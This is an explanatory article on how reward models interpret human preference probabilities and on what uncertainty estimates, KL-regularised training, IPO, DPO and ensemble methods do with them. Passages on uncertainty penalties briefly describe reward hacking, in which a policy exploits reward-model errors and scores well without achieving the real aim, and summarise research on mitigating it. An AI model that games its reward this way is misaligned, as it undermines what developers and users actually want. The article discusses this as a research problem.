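The model's reward difference of 0.405 is also uncertain because it is estimated from limited training data, and further comparisons might change it. A Bayesian model replaces this single estimate with a posterior distribution over the reward differences that remain plausible after training. The table compares two normal distributions with the same mean, 0.405.

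| Standard deviation of the reward difference | Average choice probability for A | Probability that A's reward is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The average choice probability is the sigmoid of the reward difference, averaged over the distribution of plausible differences. It is the probability that the next vote goes to A. The last column is the probability that the difference is above zero. For a pair judged in isolation, it takes about 400 votes to estimate the difference with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about four for a standard deviation of 1. With 400 votes, we can be nearly certain that A has the higher reward and still expect 40% of the next votes to go to B.

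A high probability in the last column still isn't confidence that A is better by an outside standard, because the reward summarizes how people vote. If annotators consistently favor the longer of two answers, more data will make us surer that the longer answer has the higher reward, whether or not it gives better advice. Epistemic uncertainty about the reward reflects how well the model has learned from its annotators. To use it as a measure of confidence about which response is better, we also need evidence that the annotators' judgments are right.

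### How RewardUQ measures uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating this uncertainty. It assumes that every response has one fixed reward and that votes vary around it according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The variation in votes is aleatoric, meaning that more data would measure it but not remove it. All uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. This makes the calculations simple, but it treats disagreement between people and inconsistency in one person's choices as the same label noise. Some other models let each response's reward vary, but one vote per pair is not enough to estimate how much it varies.

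Three of the methods use ensembles, which are sets of models trained on the same task. If the models' rewards for a response differ widely, the data have not determined that reward well. The first method adds 20 small networks, or heads, to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The second trains eight sets of small adjustments to the language model's layers. The third uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model, to produce 20 variants of it. Each method uses the mean of the rewards as its estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

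We can compare rewards across an ensemble only if they share a common zero, because two heads can give the same preference probability while their rewards for A differ by ten points. RewardUQ therefore adds a term to the training loss that keeps each head's rewards centered near zero.

Models in an ensemble can also agree because they share the same flaws. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads, with about 2,000 adjustable weights each, on one dataset and one shared language model. These heads can disagree about how to use the language model's features, but they can't detect a feature that it lacks. If the labels favor longer responses, all ten heads are likely to learn that preference.

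The fourth method in RewardUQ uses a Laplace approximation. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training finds the best weights, and the Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around them. The distribution is narrow where a small change in the weights would make the training loss much worse. The uncertainty of a reward is then

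u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H is a matrix that grows as the training data include more comparisons. If many pairs contrasted candid with gentle advice, H is large in that direction and the model's uncertainty about candor is small. A response in an unfamiliar language may have features that hardly varied in training, which makes u large.

The full formula weights each comparison's contribution to H by p × (1 − p), where p is the preference probability. RewardUQ leaves out these weights to save computation, so u then depends on which pairs the model was trained on, not on how people voted. A thousand unanimous votes and a thousand evenly split votes on the same pairs give the same u, as one would expect of a measure of missing data.

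All four methods turn the estimate r into an interval, r ± βu, where the multiplier β sets the width. Suppose A's interval is 0.405 ± 0.3 and B's is 0 ± 0.3. The plausible differences between them range from −0.195 to 1.005, so the probability that A is preferred could lie between 0.45 and 0.73. RewardUQ counts this prediction as unconfident because the intervals overlap. If the margins were ±0.1, the probability would lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The intervals would not overlap, so RewardUQ would count the prediction as confident, even though a large minority of votes would still go to B.

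### What the RewardUQ tests found

A useful uncertainty estimate should be small when the model is right and large when it is wrong. RewardUQ counts correct and incorrect predictions separately, according to whether the intervals overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions (CT) and penalizes confident incorrect ones (CF):

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Take a model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs, 60 of them confidently, and wrong on 20, five of them confidently. Its score is 60/84 − 5/36 = 0.58. The small multiplier, 0.2, makes the score depend partly on overall accuracy. Without it, a model could score well by recognizing its errors even if it made many of them.

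RewardUQ also measures the calibration error of the predicted probabilities and checks whether the intervals contain the observed frequencies. The second test is easy to pass with very wide intervals, since the true probability always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking score partly guards against this because overlapping intervals get no credit.

The researchers trained models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each pair has a designated better response. The Laplace method did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on one of the datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the language model fixed improved greatly when it had already been tuned as a reward model. The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models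 got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Calibration errors were typically below 10 percentage points for the probabilities and 4 for the bounds, although the ensemble of heads had a much larger bound error with one 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities therefore roughly matched the benchmark's labels. RewardUQ did not test whether the methods improve a language model in later training.

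### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

Developers may hope to use model uncertainty instead of collecting many votes. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether the two match on two sets of images. In one set, up to ten people named the expression on each face. In the other, 51 people labeled each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. The researchers trained eight image classifiers on a single label per image and compared the classifiers' uncertainty with the spread of human answers.

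The rank correlation for individual classifiers was 0.42 to 0.55 on faces and 0.24 to 0.35 on the other pictures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match. Averaging uncertainty over all eight classifiers gave 0.57 on faces and 0.36 on the other pictures. The classifiers were unanimous when people were not on 33.5% of the faces and 50.4% of the other pictures.

The 50.4% sounds worse than it is, because one dissenting answer out of 51 counts as human disagreement. If every person mislabeled 2% of the pictures at random, all 51 would agree on about 36% of them, close to the observed 35.7%. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from random mistakes rather than real ambiguity, although people confused similar animals, such as deer and horses, more often than random mistakes would explain. The correlations are better evidence because they account for how divided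 people were.

Other studies find closer matches, especially when the training data include information about disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 between estimated aleatoric uncertainty and annotator disagreement when the model was trained on disagreement labels, and 0.523 when it was not. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports correlations for emotion categories in text of about 0.5 on validation data and 0.34 to 0.42 on test data.

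A model can have ample evidence that people are divided, so its epistemic uncertainty should not track disagreement especially well. But estimates do not always separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that human disagreement about faces had a correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 with the epistemic one. A face that divides people may also be unusual, or the method may misclassify some ambiguity as missing knowledge. In either case, a high epistemic score doesn't guarantee that more data would settle the question.

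None of these studies compared chatbot responses. But reward models trained on single winners have the same limitation as the image classifiers, and in the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry models were no better than chance at recognizing split pairs.

### Querying where the model knows least

The confidence reading supports collecting labels where epistemic uncertainty is high, since those labels are the most likely to change the model's estimates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates this uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation. In one mode, the latter's method compares the current best response with the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain. In another, it chooses a rival from among the strong candidates to find out which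 of them is best.

These methods depend on good uncertainty estimates and do not always beat random selection. In the study of emotion categories, querying by epistemic uncertainty collapsed, while random selection remained stable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a scheme that selects prompts by the language model's uncertainty and then filters pairs by their reward difference. Improving on random selection with the same labeling budget was difficult, possibly because responses sampled from a modern language model already provide varied and relevant comparisons.

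The choice of annotator also matters. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send each query to the person whose expertise should be most useful. If errors are independent, a vote by an expert who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20 to the log odds, as much as 5.4 votes by people who are right 60% of the time. If the other annotators share an error, more votes from the same group would only repeat it, but an expert can correct it.

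Developers need to check this accuracy instead of inferring it from a job title. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on 18% of pairs. The screened experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of pairs. Some of those disagreements may involve ties, but such frequent disagreement suggests that many pairs had no single standard that both experts could apply reliably. Asking experts is most useful for factual claims, calculations and other matters that they can check.

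### Penalizing uncertain rewards

A policy trained to maximize rewards may find responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Developers can reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted reward = r − λu,

where λ controls the size of the penalty. An ensemble allows similar adjustments. Suppose five reward models score one response at about 2 and another at 4, 3.5, 3, 1 and 0.5. The second has the higher average, 2.4, but subtracting half the variance reduces it to 1.4 and leaves the first near 2. Using the lowest of the five scores also favors the first response.

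In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give each response a reward distribution with a mean and a spread. They calculate the preference probability by averaging the sigmoid of the reward difference over the two responses' distributions, and define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses. When they used this uncertainty as a penalty, they report, the policy kept improving for longer and reached a higher win rate than with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

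A high value of their uncertainty measure could mean either that votes conflict or that the input is unlike the training data, and only the second is a clear reason to collect more data. When the researchers reversed a growing fraction of the training labels, the measure rose until half were reversed and then fell. It was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, which resembled the training data. Overlap also depends on the reward itself. If two distributions have equal spreads, their overlap falls from 1 to 0.14 as their means move four standard deviations apart. A response with an unusually high reward may therefore receive a small penalty, although such rewards most need checking.

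*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards both when the models in an ensemble disagree and when annotators' ratings vary. The method assumes that reward errors tend to be larger when either kind of uncertainty is higher. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without achieving the real aim. But the tests used grid worlds, simulated robots and synthetic annotators, so they provide little evidence about people who disagree over advice.

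Unlike a penalty for missing data, a penalty for disagreement can lower an answer's score just because users want different things. Suppose 60% of users rate the candid loan answer 9 out of 10 and the other 40% rate it 3. Its average is 6.6 and its standard deviation is 2.9. A bland answer that everyone rates 5 has a lower average, but if the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the bland answer wins 5 to 3.7. This could be reasonable for a developer who wants to avoid strong dislike. But the confidence reading doesn't support the penalty if the ratings accurately report what different users want, because there is no error to guard against.

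### Abstaining

A developer can also have people judge the pairs on which the model is too uncertain. In the ranking-score example above, sending people every pair whose intervals overlap leaves the model with 65 predictions, of which 60 are correct. Accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, but people must judge the other 35 pairs, including 20 that the model had predicted correctly.

Abstention prevents errors only as well as the uncertainty estimate identifies them. It also doesn't reliably send people the cases that people disagree about. Singh and Pakrashi kept only images on which the classifiers' average confidence exceeded 0.95. This almost eliminated disagreement among the classifiers, but average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.247 to 0.156 on faces and from 0.075 to 0.057 on the other pictures.

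### Why a reward difference near zero is a poor signal

Some methods skip these estimates and treat a small reward difference as a sign of uncertainty. A difference of zero makes the next vote hard to predict, but we can't tell from it whether the model lacks data, whether people disagree or whether the choice matters.

Suppose 400 people have split evenly on one pair of responses, so the estimated reward difference is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a second pair, the model has little similar training data, and the estimated difference is 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A method that looks for small differences would query the first pair, even though the standard deviation of its preference probability is only about 0.025. For the second pair, that standard deviation is about 0.19, and there is a 9% chance that the response with the lower estimated reward is actually the better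 one. A few more votes would therefore be much more informative on the second pair.

Even among pairs with equal scores, the right action depends on the cause.

| Why the scores are nearly equal | What more votes would do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The responses differ in one unimportant word | Confirm that people are indifferent | Nothing, since either response will do |
| Users want different advice | Confirm the even split | Deciding whose preference to follow, or personalizing the answer |
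| The model has seen few similar pairs | Move the estimate, possibly a long way | Collecting more votes |
| Annotators cannot tell which factual claim is true | Add more guesses | Asking an expert or checking the claim |

Abstaining in the first row would waste a reviewer's time, and penalizing both responses in the second would discourage answers that many users want. A large reward difference can be just as misleading. If annotators all prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the model may give the false answer a much higher reward with little epistemic uncertainty, and only checking against an outside standard will reveal the error.

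## Training: what optimisation does with a probability of 0.6

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, a 60% preference for one answer can lead the language model to give that answer 98% of the time. The size of this shift depends on a penalty that developers usually set for other reasons. The result may be what they want or a serious distortion, depending on what the 0.6 meant and what they are trying to achieve.

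### From a reward difference to a policy

The policy is the language model in training, and π(y) is the probability that it gives response y to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref. Developers want high rewards but keep the policy near the reference to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. They therefore maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref), where KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

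The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the weight of this divergence against the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the quantity to maximize becomes

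β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. For two responses, Z cancels and we get

odds of A to B = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

In the loan example, the reward difference is 0.405 and its exponential is 1.5. If the reference policy gives the candid answer (A) and the hint equally often, the odds of A after training are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10 = 57.7, and A's probability is 98.3%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses the same formula and notes that as β approaches zero, the policy always gives whichever response has the higher reward.

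Developers do use small penalties. Fang and colleagues set theirs to 0.02 when they trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A penalty that small would turn odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 640 million to 1 at the optimum, although a short training run would stop well before reaching it.

The result also depends on the starting policy, which is also the reference. If it gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, A ends at 14.3% with β = 1 and at 86.5% with β = 0.1. A β of 1 therefore reproduces the 60% only if the reference policy gives A and B equally often.

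### Whether 60% should become 98%

A policy that copies a 60–40 split also copies any mistakes that produced it. If an annotator consistently prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time, nobody benefits when the policy gives B 40% of the time, and sharpening removes those errors. The choice-propensity reading also allows for an annotator who really does favor candor on some days and caution on others. If the prompt doesn't show which preference applies, A is still the better guess, but asking the user a question first might work better than giving either answer.

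On the population-share reading, a policy that gives A 98.3% of the time satisfies an average of 59.7 users in 100, close to the maximum of 60. This suits a developer who wants majority rule, but the 40 users who prefer the hint get it only about once in 60 requests. If a developer wants output proportional to users' preferences, a β chosen to prevent reward errors won't necessarily produce it.

If 0.6 is the confidence that A is better and the policy has to answer now, A is the best choice, however weak the evidence. But training also magnifies errors in the evidence. Suppose a few unrepresentative labels raise the preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6. At β = 0.1, the policy moves from an even split to choosing A 98.3% of the time. If the developer then collects feedback only on the policy's own answers, B appears so rarely that the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Under the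 confidence reading, concentrating on A makes sense as a final decision, but while more evidence is easy to collect, it is better to keep both answers in use or penalize uncertain rewards.

### Optimizing the probability itself

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proposes maximizing the preference probability instead of the reward. In its method, identity preference optimization (IPO), the value of a response is its average chance of beating a comparison response, and the KL penalty remains.

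Suppose half the comparison responses are A and half are B. A scores 0.5 against another copy of A and 0.6 against B, so its average value is 0.55, and B's is 0.45. The difference of 0.1 replaces the reward difference in the formula for the optimum. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of A over B are exp(0.1 / 0.1) = 2.72, so the policy gives A 73.1% of the time.

| Preference probability for A | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.1 | IPO, weight 0.1 |
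|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | Above 99.99% | 98.2% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The last two columns use the same penalty weight, which makes the methods look more different than they are. Near an even split, the log odds rise about four times as fast as the probability, so an IPO weight of 0.1 is comparable to a β of 0.4. With a β of 0.4, ordinary reward maximization would produce A 73.4% of the time.

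The important difference arises as agreement approaches 100%. The log odds then grow without limit and outweigh any penalty, whereas in IPO the difference in value between the two responses can't exceed 0.5, so the penalty always has some effect.

This matters most when each pair has only one label, because a single vote looks like unanimous agreement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward. If the policy can fit every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, for any β. Sun and colleagues cite this overfitting among the known objections to the Bradley–Terry model. IPO instead gives each label a finite target. With a weight of 0.1, a vote for A sets a target of +5 for the change in A's log odds relative to the reference, and a vote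 for B sets a target of −5. If six votes in ten go to A, the average is +1, which gives the 73.1% in the table. A separately trained reward model often avoids infinite scores because pairs share the same network and training stops early. The size of the scores then depends partly on when training stops.

IPO also suits some aims better than reward maximization does. The number of users who get the answer they prefer rises in proportion to the share who prefer it, and the expected number of correct answers rises in proportion to confidence. The reward difference is the log odds, so moving from 99% to 99.99% doubles it, from 4.6 to 9.2, but adds fewer than one satisfied user in 100. Maximizing the reward makes more sense if the random utility model is literally true, because a larger reward difference then means a larger average benefit.

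### Matching the split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for cases where training nearly eliminates minority preferences. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, they attribute it to the KL penalty and propose a regularizer that preserves the split. With the simplest version of this regularizer, training maximizes the average reward plus the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The earlier derivation applies if we set β to 1 and treat all responses as equally likely at the start. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so the policy gives A 1.5 times as often as B even if the reference policy strongly favored B.

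Ignoring the reference policy creates a problem for text, because there are far more bad strings of words than good ones. A response that scores ten points below A has 0.00005 times A's weight, but a million such responses together have 45 times A's weight. The policy would then produce mostly poor text, even though it matched the preference probability for every pair. Xiao and colleagues use a conditional version of their method for language generation.

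The population-share reading supports preference matching if the aim is to produce each response in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. The method is a poor choice when one of the responses contains an error. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 annotators chose a hint containing a false claim, so a policy that matched the votes would repeat that claim in 40% of its answers.

### Why the reward model may rank a minority's choice first

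Preference matching reproduces the reward model's probabilities, which can favour the wrong response when people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, shows that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging. Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by their average share of the vote against the alternatives.

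If annotators compare every pair equally often, training stops changing a response's score when its total predicted wins across all opponents equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same opponents, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average vote share.

Suppose the loan question has a third answer, C, which advises the user to forgive the debt. Of every 100 people, 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each alternative with 60% of the vote. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B has the highest Borda count. The best-fitting scores place B about 0.305 above A. The model's preference probability for A over B is then 0.42, although 60% of people prefer A. If the policy starts with all three answers equally likely, training at β = 0.1 makes it give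 B about 95% of the time.

Some developers might welcome this outcome, since nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. But it violates majority rule, because 60 people prefer A to both alternatives. The winner also depends on which responses annotators compared. If the dataset left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would win.

Borda count does not cause this problem if people share one ranking and depart from it only by mistake, more often on close pairs. Average vote shares then follow the shared ranking, so the scores put the responses in the right order. This case fits the choice-propensity and confidence readings, but usually not the population-share reading.

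Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by having the model predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that hidden disagreement can show up as a wide spread. Comparisons alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scores in such a model, but the two thresholds later introduced by Fang and colleagues do.

### Using several reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that methods based on a single score risk oversimplifying people's differences, however carefully developers adjust the training. It instead uses an ensemble of reward functions, each of which votes for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

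Five equally weighted reward functions can represent a 60% share exactly if three of them score A higher. Developers then train a separate policy on each function. If the two answers' rewards differ by 0.405 under every function and β is 0.1, three policies give A 98.3% of the time and two give it 1.7% of the time. A user assigned to a policy at random therefore gets A 59.7% of the time, so the mixture nearly preserves the 60% share even though each policy almost always gives the same answer. Developers can also show users one answer from each policy. Letting users choose a policy instead could give everyone the answer they prefer.

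A small ensemble of reward functions can come fairly close to the population's shares. If k annotators are drawn at random, each one's reward function gets equal weight, and a fraction p of the population prefers A, then the number of functions that favor A follows a binomial distribution. The expected squared error of the ensemble's share is therefore p(1 − p) / k, which is at most 1 / (4k). The same limit applies to the average over all pairs, so at least one ensemble must have an average squared error no larger than this. The bound is 0.031 for eight functions, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points, and 0.01 for 25 functions, which corresponds to ten points.

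The proof assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences that a reward function can express. It shows that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give developers a way to find one, because they can't see annotators' reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is intractable in general (NP-hard), even when there is only one prompt and every vote share is known.

The researchers therefore build the ensemble one model at a time:

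1. They train the first reward model on vote fractions, minimizing the squared difference between each fraction and the sigmoid of the reward difference.
2. They count the model's higher-scoring response as its vote and subtract the ensemble's current share from the fraction of annotators. If 60% prefer A and the first model votes for A, the remainder is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
3. They train the next model on these remainders. A negative remainder pushes its prediction for A toward zero, so it tends to vote for B.
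4. They choose new weights for all the models to reduce the total error. For this pair alone, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would fit perfectly.

They then repeat the last three steps. Because the weights must be the same for every pair, an 80–20 split on another pair may require more models.

The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight models, each starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit summaries. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote fractions better than any single function that always votes for one response. The improvement leveled off at about six models.

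The baseline is weaker than an ordinary reward model because it can only vote for one response in each pair. When A has a 60% share, a single function that always votes for A has a squared error of 0.16, but a Bradley–Terry model could predict 0.6 and have no error. The results therefore show that several decisive functions can preserve a split that one decisive function loses, but not that an ensemble predicts shares better than one ordinary reward model. Preserving the split is relevant if training turns each reward model into a decisive policy, but the researchers did not train the policies. To check that the ensemble's members differed, they compared the members' rankings of 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed in every ensemble, but least for the Reddit data.

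The policies in a calibrated ensemble also need not match the views of any real group. If 60% of people favor candor about loans and 60% favor candor about unpaid invoices, these may be the same people or overlapping groups, and the vote shares don't show which. A policy could therefore combine opinions that hardly anyone holds together. The researchers acknowledge that the true groups can't be recovered without annotator identities, and they aim only to reproduce the pairwise shares.

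### Vote fractions or majority labels

A developer who keeps a single reward model still has to decide whether to train it on vote fractions or on the majority's choice. With a vote fraction of 0.6, the loss for that pair is lowest at a reward difference of 0.405, but with the majority's choice it keeps falling as the difference grows.

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models in both ways and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows results for their 1-billion-parameter models and for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref. HelpSteer3 is a successor to HelpSteer2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

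| Training data | Accuracy, vote fractions | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, vote fractions | Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |

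Neither method is consistently more accurate, and each is more accurate in one of the two MultiPref rows. Vote fractions give better Brier scores in four of the five rows. On a second benchmark, of human preferences, they give better Brier scores in all five cases, although by only 0.0001 for HelpSteer2. Majority labels seem to make models' predictions more extreme without making them reliably more accurate, so wrong predictions worsen the Brier score more.

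We can't tell from these results whether a prediction of 0.6 matches a 60% share of people, because the benchmarks record only one winner per pair. Fang and colleagues also removed evenly split pairs before training, so neither kind of model learned from the pairs people disagreed about most. The better Brier scores are a practical reason to keep vote fractions, whichever meaning we give the probability.

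### Losses that assume flipped labels

Two other adjustments start from the idea that some recorded winners are wrong. Label smoothing replaces each hard label of 1 with a slightly lower number, such as 0.9, and each 0 with 0.1. A noise-corrected loss leaves the labels alone but assumes that each had some chance ε of being flipped, so that

P(recorded winner is A) = (1 − ε) × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + ε × sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)).

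Although both adjustments are meant to handle label errors, they move the preference probability in opposite directions. Suppose A wins 60% of the recorded comparisons and ε is 0.1. Smoothing changes the average label to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the model learns a preference probability of 0.58. Training with the noise-corrected loss instead gives the probability that would produce 60% after a tenth of the labels were flipped, which is (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts out equally likely to give A or B ends up giving A 96.2% of the time with smoothing and 99.4% with correction.

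Smoothing limits how much a model can learn from any one label. If each pair has a single winner, labelled 0.9 instead of 1, the best reward difference is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of infinity, which also reduces overfitting in DPO. But smoothing gives the same label to every pair, whether the full vote was ten to zero or six to four. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* therefore distinguishes smoothed labels from the observed vote fractions its method needs.

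With a flip rate of 30%, the correction turns a recorded 60% into 75%. On the confidence reading, that can be the right inference if the developer has measured the error rate. On the choice-propensity reading, the correction is right for random slips, such as the 10% of choices that Christiano and colleagues assumed were made at random. But if 40% of people prefer the hint, no labels are flipped, and the correction wrongly changes a true share of 60% to 75%.

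Even where labels are wrong, one flip rate ε may not suit every pair. Sun and colleagues assume that errors become more common as the true scores get closer together. In their example, response quality is normally distributed and annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, which rises to 77.8% if either their skill or the spread in quality doubles. A constant ε would correct too much on obvious pairs and too little on close ones. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, since these tend to differ more in quality and should be easier to label correctly.

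### Labels for slight and strong preferences

To use labels such as "slightly better" in Bradley–Terry training, developers have to choose a number for each label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats "slightly better" as a soft label of 0.75, a tie as 0.5 and "better" as 1. Training on a label of 0.75 moves the reward difference toward ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the response. This assumption can easily fail. If everyone finds an answer slightly better because it lacks a typo, the average label is 0.75, but the true share is 100%. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the number a clear meaning, but annotators would then be guessing what other people prefer instead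 of reporting how strongly they prefer it themselves.

If the assumption holds, finer labels reduce noise. For a true share of 0.6, labels of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.24. With ties allowed, annotators could give 0.5 80% of the time and 1 the other 20%. These labels have the same average but a variance of only 0.04, so the model can learn the share from fewer of them.

Liu and colleagues tested this with labels simulated from another reward model's probabilities. They made the labels have the correct average and set the intermediate levels of their five-level scale at 0.2 and 0.8. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% when trained on the exact probabilities. The accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 82.4% to 87.0%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were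 less than one percentage point. The experiment supports using finer labels when their values are correct, but it can't show that people who choose "slightly better" mean 75%.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected strengths from human annotators, scored 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They compared the ordinary loss with two losses that use the strength m:

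margin loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The margin loss pushes the rewards further apart for stronger preferences, but the sigmoid of the reward difference then no longer equals the share of people who chose A. If 60% of people choose A and everyone's preference is slight, the reward difference that minimises the loss is 0.73, compared with 0.405 without the margin, and its sigmoid is 0.675. An engineer who reads this as the share who prefer A will overestimate it by 7.5 percentage points.

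The scaled loss counts a strong preference as several votes. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 think B is much better, A has a weight of 60 and B 120. The preference probability for A is then one third, and a policy trained with a small β would nearly always give B. This suits a developer who wants to maximize total benefit, because it reflects both how many people prefer each response and how strongly. But it assumes that a "much better" is worth exactly three times as much as a "slightly better", and that people use these words in the same way.

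Wang and colleagues left few such conflicts in the data. They averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair, then removed pairs with widely spread annotations and those whose rounded average was zero. Strength therefore mainly determined how much each agreed preference counted in training, rather than which side won a dispute. Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. The scaled loss was therefore modestly better at choosing the right winner. The benchmark doesn't test whether the strengths have the right numerical values or whether the resulting probabilities match anyone's preferences.

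### Does only the order of the rewards matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. They reason that the model is there to help find good responses, so it is enough to learn the true reward up to any transformation that preserves order. Such a transformation may change the preference probabilities, but they say it won't affect the results of optimisation. On this view, we needn't settle what 0.6 means as long as the better response gets the higher score.

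Only the order of the rewards matters when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose each sample is equally likely to be A or B. The chance that at least one of four samples is A is 93.8%, and if A is among them, the developer picks it, whether the preference probability for A is 0.51 or 0.99. Sun and colleagues mention this kind of sampling, along with contextual bandits, problems in which a system repeatedly picks one option for the situation at hand.

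The claim fails under a KL penalty, because the sizes of the reward differences matter as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves the order but has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the loan example, this moves A from 60% to 98.3%. A developer could undo that by adjusting β, but no single β can undo a transformation that stretches some reward differences more than others. Order is also not enough to compare policies by average reward. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The second has the higher average, 1.5. Replacing every reward with its square root keeps the responses in the same order, but the second policy's average falls to 0.87 while the first's stays at 1.

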